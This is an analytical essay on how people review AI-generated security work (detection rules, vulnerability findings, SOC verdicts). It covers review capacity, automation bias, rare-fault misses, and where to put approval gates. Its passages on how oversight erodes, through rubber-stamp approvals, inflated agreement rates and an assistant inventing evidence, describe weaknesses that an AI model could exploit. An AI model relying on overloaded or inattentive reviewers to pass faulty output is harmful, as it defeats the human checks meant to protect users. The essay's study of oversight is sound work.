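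The previous month, AI systems had helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used to build websites. IBTimes UK reports that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, told organisations to install the fixes or take vulnerable systems offline until they could. Each extra day spent testing a patch is therefore another day exposed or offline.

An AI-written rule could also have caused an outage without being recognised as AI-written, because companies that blame a "software bug" or an "internal update" rarely say whether a person or a model wrote the faulty part.

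## How many machine-made changes can people review?

In the last four months of 2025, RuleForge produced detection rules much faster than Amazon's engineers wrote them by hand. Garg and colleagues report a 336% productivity advantage, which presumably means RuleForge produced 4.36 rules for each one an engineer wrote. During those months, the team limited the number of CVEs that RuleForge processed to avoid overwhelming the engineers who reviewed the results.

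Amazon withholds the absolute counts, so outsiders can't calculate how many rules each engineer reviewed or how much of RuleForge's capacity went unused. A ratio of 4.36 to 1 could mean 436 rules against 100, or 4,360 against 1,000. The ratio also compares numbers of rules rather than hours of work. A fair comparison would count the time engineers spent reviewing machine-written rules as part of the work of producing them.

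According to the paper, machine output rose 419% from an earlier baseline, and manual output rose 38%. If both baselines cover the same period, total output grew to a little over three times its earlier level. Engineers review both kinds of rule, so their review workload probably grew by a similar factor.

### Twenty minutes or four hours

Suppose a system like RuleForge wrote one rule for each of the 48,000 flaws published in 2025. No team would want all of these, since many of the flaws can't be detected in web requests, but the total is a useful upper limit for working out how many reviewers such a system might need:

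engineers needed = rules × hours per review ÷ working hours per engineer per year

At 20 minutes per rule, the reviews take 16,000 hours, which is a year's work for about nine full-time engineers at 1,800 hours each. At four hours per rule, they take 192,000 hours, which would require about 107 engineers. A large company could hire nine people for this, but very few could find 107.

Twenty minutes is probably enough to read a short rule, open the official record of the flaw and look through a list of matched requests. Four hours might allow the engineer to study the public attack code and try it on a vulnerable server. The 20-minute review would therefore miss faults that appear only when the rule runs.

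Nine engineers is also optimistic, because each would have to review about 22 rules every working day, with no other duties and no loss of attention. If one rule in five came back for a second full review, the team would need almost 11 people.

### Delays near full capacity

A team with just enough reviewers for the average day will still have long delays, because work arrives unevenly. The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, items that arrive at random, and review times that vary at random around an average. If the reviewer can handle c items a day and a items arrive, then as long as a is less than c:

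average days from arrival to decision = 1 ÷ (c − a)

For a reviewer who can handle 10 items a day, this gives:

| Arrivals per day | Average time to a decision | Average number of undecided items |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |

If a reviewer can handle 10 items a day, an increase from 9 to 9.5 arriving each day is less than 6%, but it doubles the delay because it halves the reviewer's spare capacity. If 20 extra items arrive at once, a reviewer who normally receives 5 a day clears them in about four days, while one who receives 9.5 a day takes about 40 days.

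If two such reviewers share one queue and 19 items arrive each day, they decide each item in about one day on average instead of two. But real security work is less regular than the model, since one serious disclosure can produce many urgent rules and patches on the same day. Attackers began trying to exploit React2Shell within hours, so even a two-day average would have been too slow. A team can put urgent items first, but everything else then waits longer.

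RuleForge's intake limit keeps the reviewers' queue short by holding flaws back before the system writes rules for them. Those flaws still have no rule but don't appear as overdue reviews, so anyone judging how well the process keeps up would need to count them too.

### When arrivals exceed capacity

If 12 items arrive each day and the reviewer can handle 10, the backlog grows by two a day. After 250 working days it reaches 500, and a new item waits about 50 days. Unless the team can hire more reviewers or reduce the intake, it has to let items wait, select some for review, review a random sample, review faster, or remove the gate.

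A rule about an old flaw that nobody is exploiting may be able to wait for review. But delaying a recommendation to isolate a laptop during an attack for long has the same effect as refusing it. Selecting items for review by risk lets people spend their time where a mistake would do the most harm, provided that someone can judge the risk beforehand.

Reviewing a random sample is a good way to estimate how many items are faulty, but a poor way to keep faulty items out of use. If 50 of 1,000 rules are faulty and an engineer reviews 100 at random, the sample will include about five faulty rules, and about 45 will go into use without review. The team can still learn from the sample that the generating system has a problem.

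To review 12 items in the time for 10, a reviewer has to spend a sixth less time on each. This is the easiest change to make without anyone deciding to, because the approval record looks the same whether the review took two minutes or 20. Removing the gate is at least visible, and the team can then decide which automated checks should replace it.

SOC analysts face the same choices with alerts. Ndichu and colleagues define the uninvestigated rate as the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. If 12 alerts arrive each day and analysts handle 10 and let the other two expire, the rate is 17%. The survey describes analysts under sustained load who suppress whole types of alert with blanket rules, skim the queue by severity, and rely too heavily on their tools' severity scores. Overloaded analysts may be choosing which items to review and removing gates without any policy for doing so.

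### A company that doubled its output

The best long-term evidence about reviewing a growing volume of changes comes from ordinary software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A merged pull request is a proposed code change that has been added to the shared code.

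By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. About 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

| Measure | Earlier level | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
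| Share a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share reviewed by an automated AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. Reviewers handled the extra load mainly through these approvals without comment, though such an approval may still follow a careful reading.

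The volume of pull requests also grew, so human reviewers did more work in total while covering a smaller share of the code. If the earlier shares applied to the early-2025 volume, people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests by the end, and the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

Review also became slower. After controlling for the author, the month and the size of the change, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge or rejection. They also received about 9% more human comments, but no more rounds of revision. The time within which 90% of pull requests with human comments were finished rose from about 63 hours before the increase in volume to a peak of about 114 hours, and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered faster because more changes skipped this kind of review.

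Merge and revert rates changed little. Developers merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Once the researchers allowed for each author's workload, authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are the strongest evidence that the company lost little by reviewing less.

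Revert rates are weaker evidence for security work. Developers revert a change when somebody notices a problem, but nobody may have a reason to check a detection rule that never matches an attack. The number of failures can also grow while the revert rate stays stable, if people make more changes. He et al. estimate that a developer's use of AI was associated with 1.4 times as many reverts and 1.8 times as many pull requests.

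The company may not be typical, since it set no limit on spending for AI tools and many of its projects were new. Two other studies looked at public code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from AI agents merged faster on average than human ones, perhaps because the tasks were narrower. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI tool closed without explicit review. A quick merge can therefore mean that a change was easy to review or that nobody reviewed it.

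*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, across 224 organisations, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors produced most of it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% before such agents were in use, so AI can't explain the whole shortfall.

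Some projects seem to choose carefully which changes to leave unreviewed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, in projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests received no review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes.

AI tools can save reviewers time, but they also give them more to check. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people and found that 82% had used AI for reviewing and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. It also found that 89% check whether AI-written review comments are valid.

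### People who check AI-found vulnerabilities

Anthropic publishes the absolute counts that Amazon withholds, though for a different kind of gate. It uses its Claude models to search open-source software for unknown flaws, then sends many of the findings to six outside security firms, which check them before the software's maintainers receive a report. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the checkers reproduce the problem, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write a detailed report.

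The November figures below come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026). The May figures come from VPN Central's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found over 10,000 serious security flaws* (2026), which quotes an earlier version of the dashboard.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
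| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Some of the reported flaws are not among the confirmed ones. By November, Anthropic had sent maintainers 3,225 findings without the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them, while 1,862 reports had gone through the outside firms. The company calls human triage "the rate limiting step" and acknowledges that many confirmed bugs remain unreported because of limited capacity.

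Between the two dates, the firms reviewed about 27 findings a day, while the list of candidates grew by about 91 a day. Some of that growth may reflect a wider count, since the November total covers several Claude models and the May total may have covered only Mythos Preview. Excluding the reports sent directly, about 28,400 candidates were still waiting for review. At 27 a day, the firms would need almost three years to review them, even if the models found nothing more. The security company VulnCheck had used the May figures to estimate that the backlog would take about 2.4 years, and warned that attackers might find some of the same flaws first.

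The backlog counts candidates, some of which may not be real vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that nobody has checked yet. The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic gives priority to the most serious ones, so the share may differ for the rest.

By May, human reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated as high or critical. They rejected 165 (9%) and lowered the severity rating of another 493 (28%). If a team uses the model's rating to choose what people see first, more than a third of the findings at the front of the queue might not belong there.

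Faster checking would also send more work to the maintainers, who had patched only about 12% of the reported flaws by November. In May, some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, offered to check Claude's findings itself. While three Anthropic researchers were confirming the first Firefox bug and submitting it with a proposed patch, Claude found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. According to Anthropic, a Mozilla researcher then encouraged the team to send everything in bulk without validating each finding. This removed an approval gate at Anthropic, but someone at Mozilla still had to decide which crashes mattered. A company with paid security staff can make that offer more easily than a small volunteer project.

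### How curl coped with the reports

The open-source project curl shows what it is like to receive a flood of machine-made submissions. Curl transfers data over the internet, and its developers estimate that it has about 30 billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has described the project's security work in blog posts and weekly letters.

The project first struggled with worthless reports. In one week in December 2025, it received 12 reports through the platform HackerOne and confirmed none of them, according to *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*. It stopped paying rewards for reports on 1 February 2026. By April, the reports were much better, although almost all of them were written with AI help. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15–16% described a real vulnerability, back to the level before AI, and that many others described ordinary bugs.

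The better reports did not reduce the curl team's work. By late May, the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024. For each real vulnerability, the team has to confirm the claim, assess its importance, write a patch, find out when the flaw appeared, write a public advisory and correspond with the person who reported it. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) describes spending almost all his days on this work and worrying about his teammates' health.

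In *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*, Stenberg apologised to curl's mailing list because security reports had kept him from reviewing other people's pending code changes. A count of security reports alone would not show this effect on other reviews.

The project then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the month of July, except from customers with paid support contracts, and postponed its next release by two weeks (Stenberg, 2026, *curl summer of bliss*). The maintainers expected a surge of reports when they reopened in August, but *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026* records only seven in the first week, one of them confirmed. Stenberg later called the break "possibly our best project decision in a long while" in *What the bliss taught us* (2026).

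It isn't clear why the avalanche of reports never came. The people who search for flaws may have moved to other projects, or they may have stopped reporting what they found. In the second case, the pause would have saved the maintainers' time by leaving some flaws unreported. There was still work to do, since the September release came with ten new CVEs (Stenberg, 2026, *25 years on Apple computers*). In November, curl joined a service that regularly scans open-source projects with Anthropic's models (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

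### What better filtering can do

Teams can also improve the automatic filtering that comes before human review, so that a larger share of the changes people review are good. Garg and colleagues credit RuleForge's judge model with reducing the burden of manual review in this way. In the earlier illustration, better filtering would let engineers approve the same 30 good rules after 35 reviews instead of 45.

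A modest cut like this can greatly reduce delays. If the same filter reduced arrivals from 9.5 a day to 7.4, the average time to a decision would fall from two days to about 0.4 days. The team could instead use the time saved to take in more proposed rules, and 45 reviews would then yield about 39 good rules instead of 30.

People who submit work can also do some of the filtering. In *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) points out that an almost unlimited number of researchers can send reports to a handful of maintainers, and asks researchers to make each report as easy as possible to handle. An AI system could likewise make a detection rule easier to review by attaching the requests the rule matched and its test results.

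A filter may discard good items, and nobody will notice unless someone checks what it rejected. Better items can also take longer to handle, as curl found, because a real report leads to a patch and an advisory rather than just a rejection.

Filtering makes each hour of review more productive when the aim is to produce good rules or confirmed flaws. When the aim is to catch faults, reviewers find fewer per review, because faulty items make up a smaller share of the queue. The outside firms, for example, rejected only about one in 17 of Anthropic's findings.

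If only one rule in 100 were faulty, an engineer who spent 20 minutes reviewing each rule would need about 33 hours on average to find a faulty one, even without missing any. That would be worth the time if the typical fault would otherwise have taken thousands of websites offline, but not if it would only have caused a few duplicate alerts.

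## Do reviewers still judge for themselves when the machine is usually right?

An engineer who has approved 50 good rules in a row may read the next one less carefully. Psychologists have studied two effects that make this likely. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss things that rarely appear, whether or not a machine is involved. A pipeline that filters well exposes reviewers to both, because its recommendations are usually right and few faulty rules are left to find.

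### Following the aid against the gauges

Automation bias can lead to an omission error, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't point it out. For example, a SOC analyst might miss an intrusion that the AI assistant failed to flag. The bias can also lead to a commission error, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite evidence against it. The analyst might, for instance, isolate a healthy server on the assistant's advice.

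In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment with 80 students. Each student completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes, steering with a joystick while watching a map and gauges. They had to press a button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

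The aid worked properly for 88 events, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction for the other six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Misses among the six events the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.9 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

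Students followed about 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, although the instruments on the same screen contradicted them. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six wrong instructions. On average, students underestimated the aid's accuracy, judging that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. Telling reviewers that an AI system makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough to make them check its work.

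The students with the aid did better overall, although Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated the results as a warning about modern cockpits. They gained about 11 correct responses on the ordinary events and lost about six on the 12 events where the aid failed. This was a net benefit because the experiment counted every event equally. If a mistake on one of those 12 events had been more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, the aid would have done more harm than good. In security work, the harm from approving a rule that takes a website offline can easily be far above that threshold.

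Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made omission and commission errors as often as people working alone, so requiring a second approval may add less protection than it appears to. Training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming signs that had not been there, so a reviewer's sincere memory of checking a rule is weak evidence that they checked it.

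### Missing what is rare

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools among other objects on a noisy background. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock tested the same idea with malicious emails. *Phishing psychology* (2019), an article by the security company Kaspersky, describes the experiment. Each of the 33 students received 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were more likely to succeed when they were rarer. Students in the 1% group saw only three attacks each. The experiment supports the general effect but can't give a precise miss rate for security work.

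Sawyer's *Cyber Vigilance* reports a similar result for people monitoring a simulated network defence task. They performed worse when the signals they were looking for were rarer and when events arrived faster, and a busy SOC has both problems.

Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes a luggage experiment with proportions closer to those at an approval gate. Volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. They missed about 20% of the weapons when there were 20 in 40 bags, and about 40% when there were 20 in 1,000 bags.

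Suppose that 20 of 1,000 candidate rules are faulty and that reviewers approve every good rule. If they catch 70% of the faulty rules, six go into production. If they catch only 40%, 12 do. The number of faulty rules in production doubles, but the approval rate rises only from 98.6% to 99.2%.

Better filtering still helps, but less than the fall in faulty rules suggests. If half of 1,000 rules are faulty and reviewers miss 7% of those, 35 faulty rules reach production. If filtering cuts the faulty rules to 10 per 1,000 and reviewers then miss 30% of them, three do. Faulty rules are then 50 times rarer in the queue but only about 12 times rarer in production.

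A particular kind of fault may be much rarer than faults in general, and therefore easier to miss. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who keeps finding overly general patterns may get better at spotting them and still miss the occasional rule that checks traffic in the wrong direction.

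Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the same cancers during routine screening than in that session.

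Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 members of the public and attributed most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. Some misses in laboratory studies are slips of the hand, since people who are allowed to correct their last answer catch some of their own mistakes. Giving reviewers a short time to withdraw an approval might help with these slips, but not with faults they never noticed.

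The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier attempts in which neither having two people search together nor forcing people to answer more slowly helped. People found more rare targets only when researchers added short bursts of searches in which targets were common and told participants how they had done, but this also caused more false alarms.

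These experiments used quick tasks, mostly with pictures. They resemble the work of an analyst who clears one alert after another much more than that of an engineer who spends 20 minutes on a rule. The engineer can read every condition and may be less likely to overlook something.

### An AI assistant in a university's SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI assistant, the Companion, in the SOC of a large university. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts during the 14-month study and designed the Companion around that work. Given an alert, it looks up the internet addresses involved, searches the logs, identifies the device and its owner, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It can't change anything in the SOC's systems. The analyst decides what to do and signs the final report.

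The data cover 108 tickets (records of alerts that someone has to resolve) from late April to the end of July 2026. Six analysts used the Companion, but three handled 100 of the tickets.

| What the analyst kept | Tickets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least some of the draft's text | 98 | 91% |
| The verdict | 72 | 67% |
| The recommendation, including "no action" | 74 | 69% |

The study's headline figure is that analysts reused the Companion's text in more than 90% of cases. However, they often kept its description of the evidence but rejected its conclusion. The Companion gave a verdict of "uncertain" or "malicious" on 70 tickets, and analysts removed its recommended action from 34 of them, or about half.

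The analysts often had good reason. On 15 tickets, the Companion was uncertain about a connection through Cloudflare's tunnelling service, which can make a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts closed these tickets as harmless because they knew that students at the university often set up such tunnels for ordinary purposes.

But when the analysts disagreed with the Companion, they made 34 verdicts less serious and only two more serious. The published counts also imply that they accepted all 38 of its "benign" verdicts. If any of those alerts came from a real intrusion, nobody caught it. There may have been no intrusions among them, since most alerts are harmless. Even if an independent expert rechecked all 38 and found no mistakes, the error rate for such verdicts could still be as high as about 8%.

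The analysts saw the Companion's draft before they reached their own verdict, so their agreement with it does not independently confirm that it was right. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge this and did not measure accuracy separately. They argue that the analysts stayed vigilant, and describe one who asked where a suspicious internet address had come from and discovered that the Companion had invented it. But that is a single case, and analysts sent the Companion a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets.

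The study also shows how acceptance can rise without the analysis improving. The researchers scored how closely each draft matched the final report. Even a report written from scratch scores about 50%, because it mentions the same devices and addresses as the draft. The median score was 70% with the Companion's original instructions. The researchers then offered revised instructions that changed only the report's layout, and the median for tickets that used them was 94%. Only 15 tickets did, and they may have differed in other ways, but the rise is large for a change of layout.

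### What Elastic means by 92% correct

In August 2026, the software company Elastic reported that AI verdicts in its own security operations centre were correct 92% of the time, up from 60%. The company sells the tools it used. It credits the improvement to better information, including instructions for investigating each type of alert, details about the employee involved, and records of how analysts had closed similar cases in the previous 30 days.

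Elastic counts a verdict as correct if it matches the reason the analyst chose when closing the case. The analyst can see the AI's verdict before choosing a reason, at the top of a summary attached to the case. The summary also appears in Slack, with a button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct". One click assigns the case to the analyst, fills in the closing notes and closes the case. Each click presumably counts as a correct verdict, regardless of how carefully the analyst investigated.

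The earlier figure of 60% may be the more independent measurement. Analysts had stopped reading the AI summaries because they didn't trust them, so the AI had little influence on how they closed cases. Once they started to rely on the summaries, their agreement with the AI would have risen even if the AI's accuracy hadn't changed.

Suppose, for illustration, that the AI is right 80% of the time. Analysts accept its verdict without checking in 60% of cases, and investigate the rest themselves without making mistakes:

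agreement = 0.60 + (0.40 × 0.80) = 92%

The extra information probably made Elastic's verdicts more accurate, and the company added the one-click button only after making the other changes. But a 92% agreement rate can't show how much of the improvement came from the AI's accuracy rather than the analysts' willingness to agree.

Elastic's instructions tell the AI agent to treat the reason an analyst chose in a past case as the truth. This helps the agent avoid repeating mistakes that analysts corrected, but a bad verdict that an analyst accepted with one click becomes an example for similar cases over the next 30 days.

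The agreement rate also depends on how common real attacks are. Elastic gives the example of a rule that raised 50 alerts, 48 of them false positives. An AI that labelled every alert a false positive would be right 96% of the time but miss both real attacks. A reader would need separate figures for harmless alerts and real attacks to judge whether the system is safe.

### Why approval rates are hard to interpret

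Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how repeated requests lead to approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. The same can happen to an analyst with a long queue of alerts.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that supervising AI agents weakens the skills that supervision requires. A person who rarely does the underlying work gets out of practice, loses track of what the system is doing, and is least prepared to step in when something unusual goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

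The paper argues a position and draws on research from many fields, including a study of essay writing and programmers' accounts of their own experience. This evidence makes it plausible that security engineers would lose the ability to review rules, but it doesn't show how quickly.

An approval rate alone can't show whether reviewers approved rules because the machine did good work or because they weren't paying attention. The same is true of RuleForge's rejection rate, which is unpublished. Suppose two teams each review the same 1,000 rules, 100 of them faulty. Both would approve 900 if one team read carefully and rejected only the faulty rules while the other rejected one rule in ten without regard to quality.

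| | Careful team | Inattentive team |
|---|---|---|
| Rules approved | 900 | 900 |
| Good rules approved | 900 | 810 |
| Faulty rules approved | 0 | 90 |
| Share of faulty rules approved | 0% | 90% |

Both teams have an approval rate of 90%. To tell them apart, someone has to know how often reviewers accept wrong output:

wrong-acceptance rate = faulty items approved ÷ all faulty items reviewed

Skitka and colleagues could calculate a rate like this because they had planned the aid's mistakes. Neither Elastic nor Banstola and colleagues can, because nobody independently established which AI verdicts were wrong. A SOC could estimate it by asking a second analyst to redo a sample of closed tickets without seeing the AI's verdict or the first analyst's, or by planting known faults in the queue.

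For early warning, Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking other records for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviewers who stop asking for more evidence. Neither sign is conclusive, because experienced reviewers also work faster and may need to ask fewer questions.

People can remain critical of machine-written work. In the survey of Snort rules, for example, reviewers gave mostly negative verdicts. But their only job was to judge four rules, and they saw no favourable machine scores for them. Someone who has just approved several hundred sound rules, each with a favourable score from a judge model, may behave differently.

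### Explanations that help and explanations that reassure

Research reviewed by Mitchell and colleagues suggests that having the machine explain its recommendation, an obvious remedy, can increase misplaced trust. People seldom examine explanations in detail, and may treat fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. A judge model's well-written paragraph about why a rule is specific could reassure an engineer even if the rule is wrong.

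Evidence that a person can check quickly seems more useful. The Companion at first described its lookups in writing, and analysts were reluctant to accept even correct descriptions. One insisted on repeating every query by hand. The researchers then made the software attach a screenshot of each page it consulted. The language model could not have generated these images because it could produce only text.

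Analysts used the Companion on 1.4% of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks of the period measured and on 48% in the last four. The researchers made other changes during this time, and the analysts' shifts also affected the figures, but the screenshots seem to have removed a real obstacle.

A screenshot can prove a fact that is irrelevant to the alert. In one case, an alert linked to an example of password-stealing malware as background. The Companion looked up that malware and wrote its report as if the program had been found on the university's computer. A genuine screenshot of the lookup would not have shown what was on that computer. The analyst rejected the verdict and closed the ticket as harmless.

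Reviewers may also be more likely to think for themselves when a system shows its uncertainty. Analysts removed the Companion's recommendation from 60% of the tickets it labelled uncertain, compared with 33% of those it labelled malicious. This may be partly because uncertain tickets are probably more often harmless. Elastic's system displays a confidence percentage, but it is instructed to write a short summary with no hedging, for "an analyst who has 5 seconds". This saves time but may remove the detail that would have made the analyst look more closely.

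### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. The recorded judgements also show how often the reviewer and the machine agree when neither has influenced the other.

Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people prefer systems without features that reduce overreliance. If a SOC makes such features optional, few analysts may use them.

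Judging first also takes time. One of the university's analysts estimated that a typical ticket took about 15 minutes by hand, and closed tickets with the Companion in a median of 7.6 minutes. If the analyst had to investigate every ticket independently before seeing the draft, the whole saving would disappear. If the SOC required this for one ticket in ten, chosen at random, the average would rise only to about 8.3 minutes:

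average time = (0.9 × 7.6) + (0.1 × 15) = 8.3 minutes

This is only a rough guide, because it treats the median as an average and the analyst's estimate as a measurement.

Judging first would add much less time to the review of a detection rule, because the engineer has to read the rule anyway. Hiding the judge model's score until the engineer has written down a verdict might add only a minute or two. The engineer could then read the judge's reasons and look for anything they had missed. But an engineer who has committed to a wrong verdict may be reluctant to change it.

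## Which automated actions need human approval, and who answers for them?

An approval gate is worth having when reviewers are likely to prevent more damage than the delay causes. Reviewers have limited time and are more likely to miss faults when faults are rare, so it makes sense to send them mainly the actions where a mistake would do serious damage. To choose those actions, a team needs to consider how easily it can undo each one, how many systems it affects, how much harm an hour of delay would do, and how often the machine is wrong.

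### When approval pays for itself

A simple rule combines these factors. Approval pays when:

p × c × L > D × h + R

- p is the chance that the proposed action is faulty
- c is the share of faults that reviewers catch
- L is the loss if a faulty action takes effect
- D is the loss from each hour of waiting
- h is the number of hours the action waits
- R is the cost of the review itself

Suppose an AI system proposes a patch for a company's servers. The patch has a 5% chance of being faulty, reviewers catch 60% of faults, and a faulty patch would cost $200,000. Approval then prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.6 × $200,000 = $6,000. The review costs $100 and delays the patch by eight hours.

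| Loss per hour of waiting | Average loss prevented | Cost of approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $6,000 | $4,100 | The gate pays, by $1,900 |
| $1,000 | $6,000 | $8,100 | The gate fails, by $2,100 |

The gate breaks even at about $738 an hour. At $1,000 an hour, it would still pay off if the reviewer answered in under 5.9 hours, so adding a reviewer may be better than removing the gate.

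The rule leaves out good changes that reviewers reject. Suppose they reject 2% of good patches, and each rejection delays the patch by another 200 hours. At $500 an hour, each of these rejections costs $100,000. That averages $1,900 for every patch submitted (0.95 × 0.02 × $100,000), which would cancel the gate's whole advantage.

Few teams have measured c, and the result depends heavily on it. If reviewers caught only 21% of faulty patches, the rate for the harder flaw in the first experiment by Braz and colleagues, approval would prevent an average loss of $2,100, which is less than either cost of waiting. A better machine can also reduce the value of approval, because it makes fewer mistakes and people tend to miss more of them when they are rare. With p at 1% and c at 40%, approval prevents an average loss of $800.

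L depends on how many systems the action reaches and how long the damage lasts. Withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty update did not repair the computers that had already crashed, so a team should check whether it can undo an action's effects as well as the action itself.

A huge potential loss can justify an approval gate against a very rare fault, but only if reviewers can catch the fault. Suppose one CrowdStrike update in 10,000 had a fault that would cause a $5 billion loss. If reviewers caught 60% of such faults, approval would save an average of $300,000 per update. But a reviewer reading the July 2024 rules would almost certainly have missed the fault, so the catch rate was close to zero and approval would have been worth very little.

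Customers bore much of the loss from that update. A security company that counts only its own losses in L will therefore require fewer approvals than its customers would want.

### Where four designs put the gate

Expel, which monitors other companies' systems for attacks, has a person check every detection rule that its AI agent drafts (Godgart, 2026, *New Ruxie power-up*). For code written by AI agents, AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* recommends more human review as the risk increases. Continuum, the security service announced by AWS (2026), requires human approval at first and lets customers relax that requirement. By contrast, Microsoft's automatic attack disruption can disconnect devices and disable accounts before an analyst approves.

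| Design | What proceeds alone | What waits for a person | What the person sees | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expel's detection agent | Finding gaps, drafting rules and correcting their format | Every drafted rule | The draft and the attack techniques it covers | Not described |
| AWS's advice for coding agents | Security scans, AI review and possibly low-risk changes | Most code changes and all irreversible actions | Scan results, the AI reviewer's findings and the specification | The pipeline can roll back a failed stage |
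| AWS Continuum | Finding and testing flaws, and any actions the customer has authorised in advance | All fixes at first, and later those the customer has not automated | The reasoning, a working exploit and the systems at risk | Rollback "where feasible" |
| Microsoft's attack disruption | Disconnecting devices and disabling accounts | Investigation, repair and reconnection | A notice of what the system has already done | An "Undo" command |

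Expel's agent starts when one of the more than 160 security tools the company supports produces a new type of alert. It checks whether an existing rule already covers the behaviour, then decides whether to write a rule, change one or merge several. Expel designed the agent to take no more than ten minutes per alert, but the company's target for putting new coverage into use is seven days. Human work and testing presumably take up most of that time. Each hour of delay does relatively little harm because Expel's analysts still receive the original alert.

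AWS recommends two human approvals for code. After the security scans, a reviewer checks whether the code does what the business needs, and after the later tests someone approves its release. AWS warns that sending every change to a person leads to approval fatigue, but it also recommends human approval for most changes. Under this advice, few changes would be approved automatically until the tools improve. AWS treats human review as a secondary control alongside automated checks that can block a change on their own.

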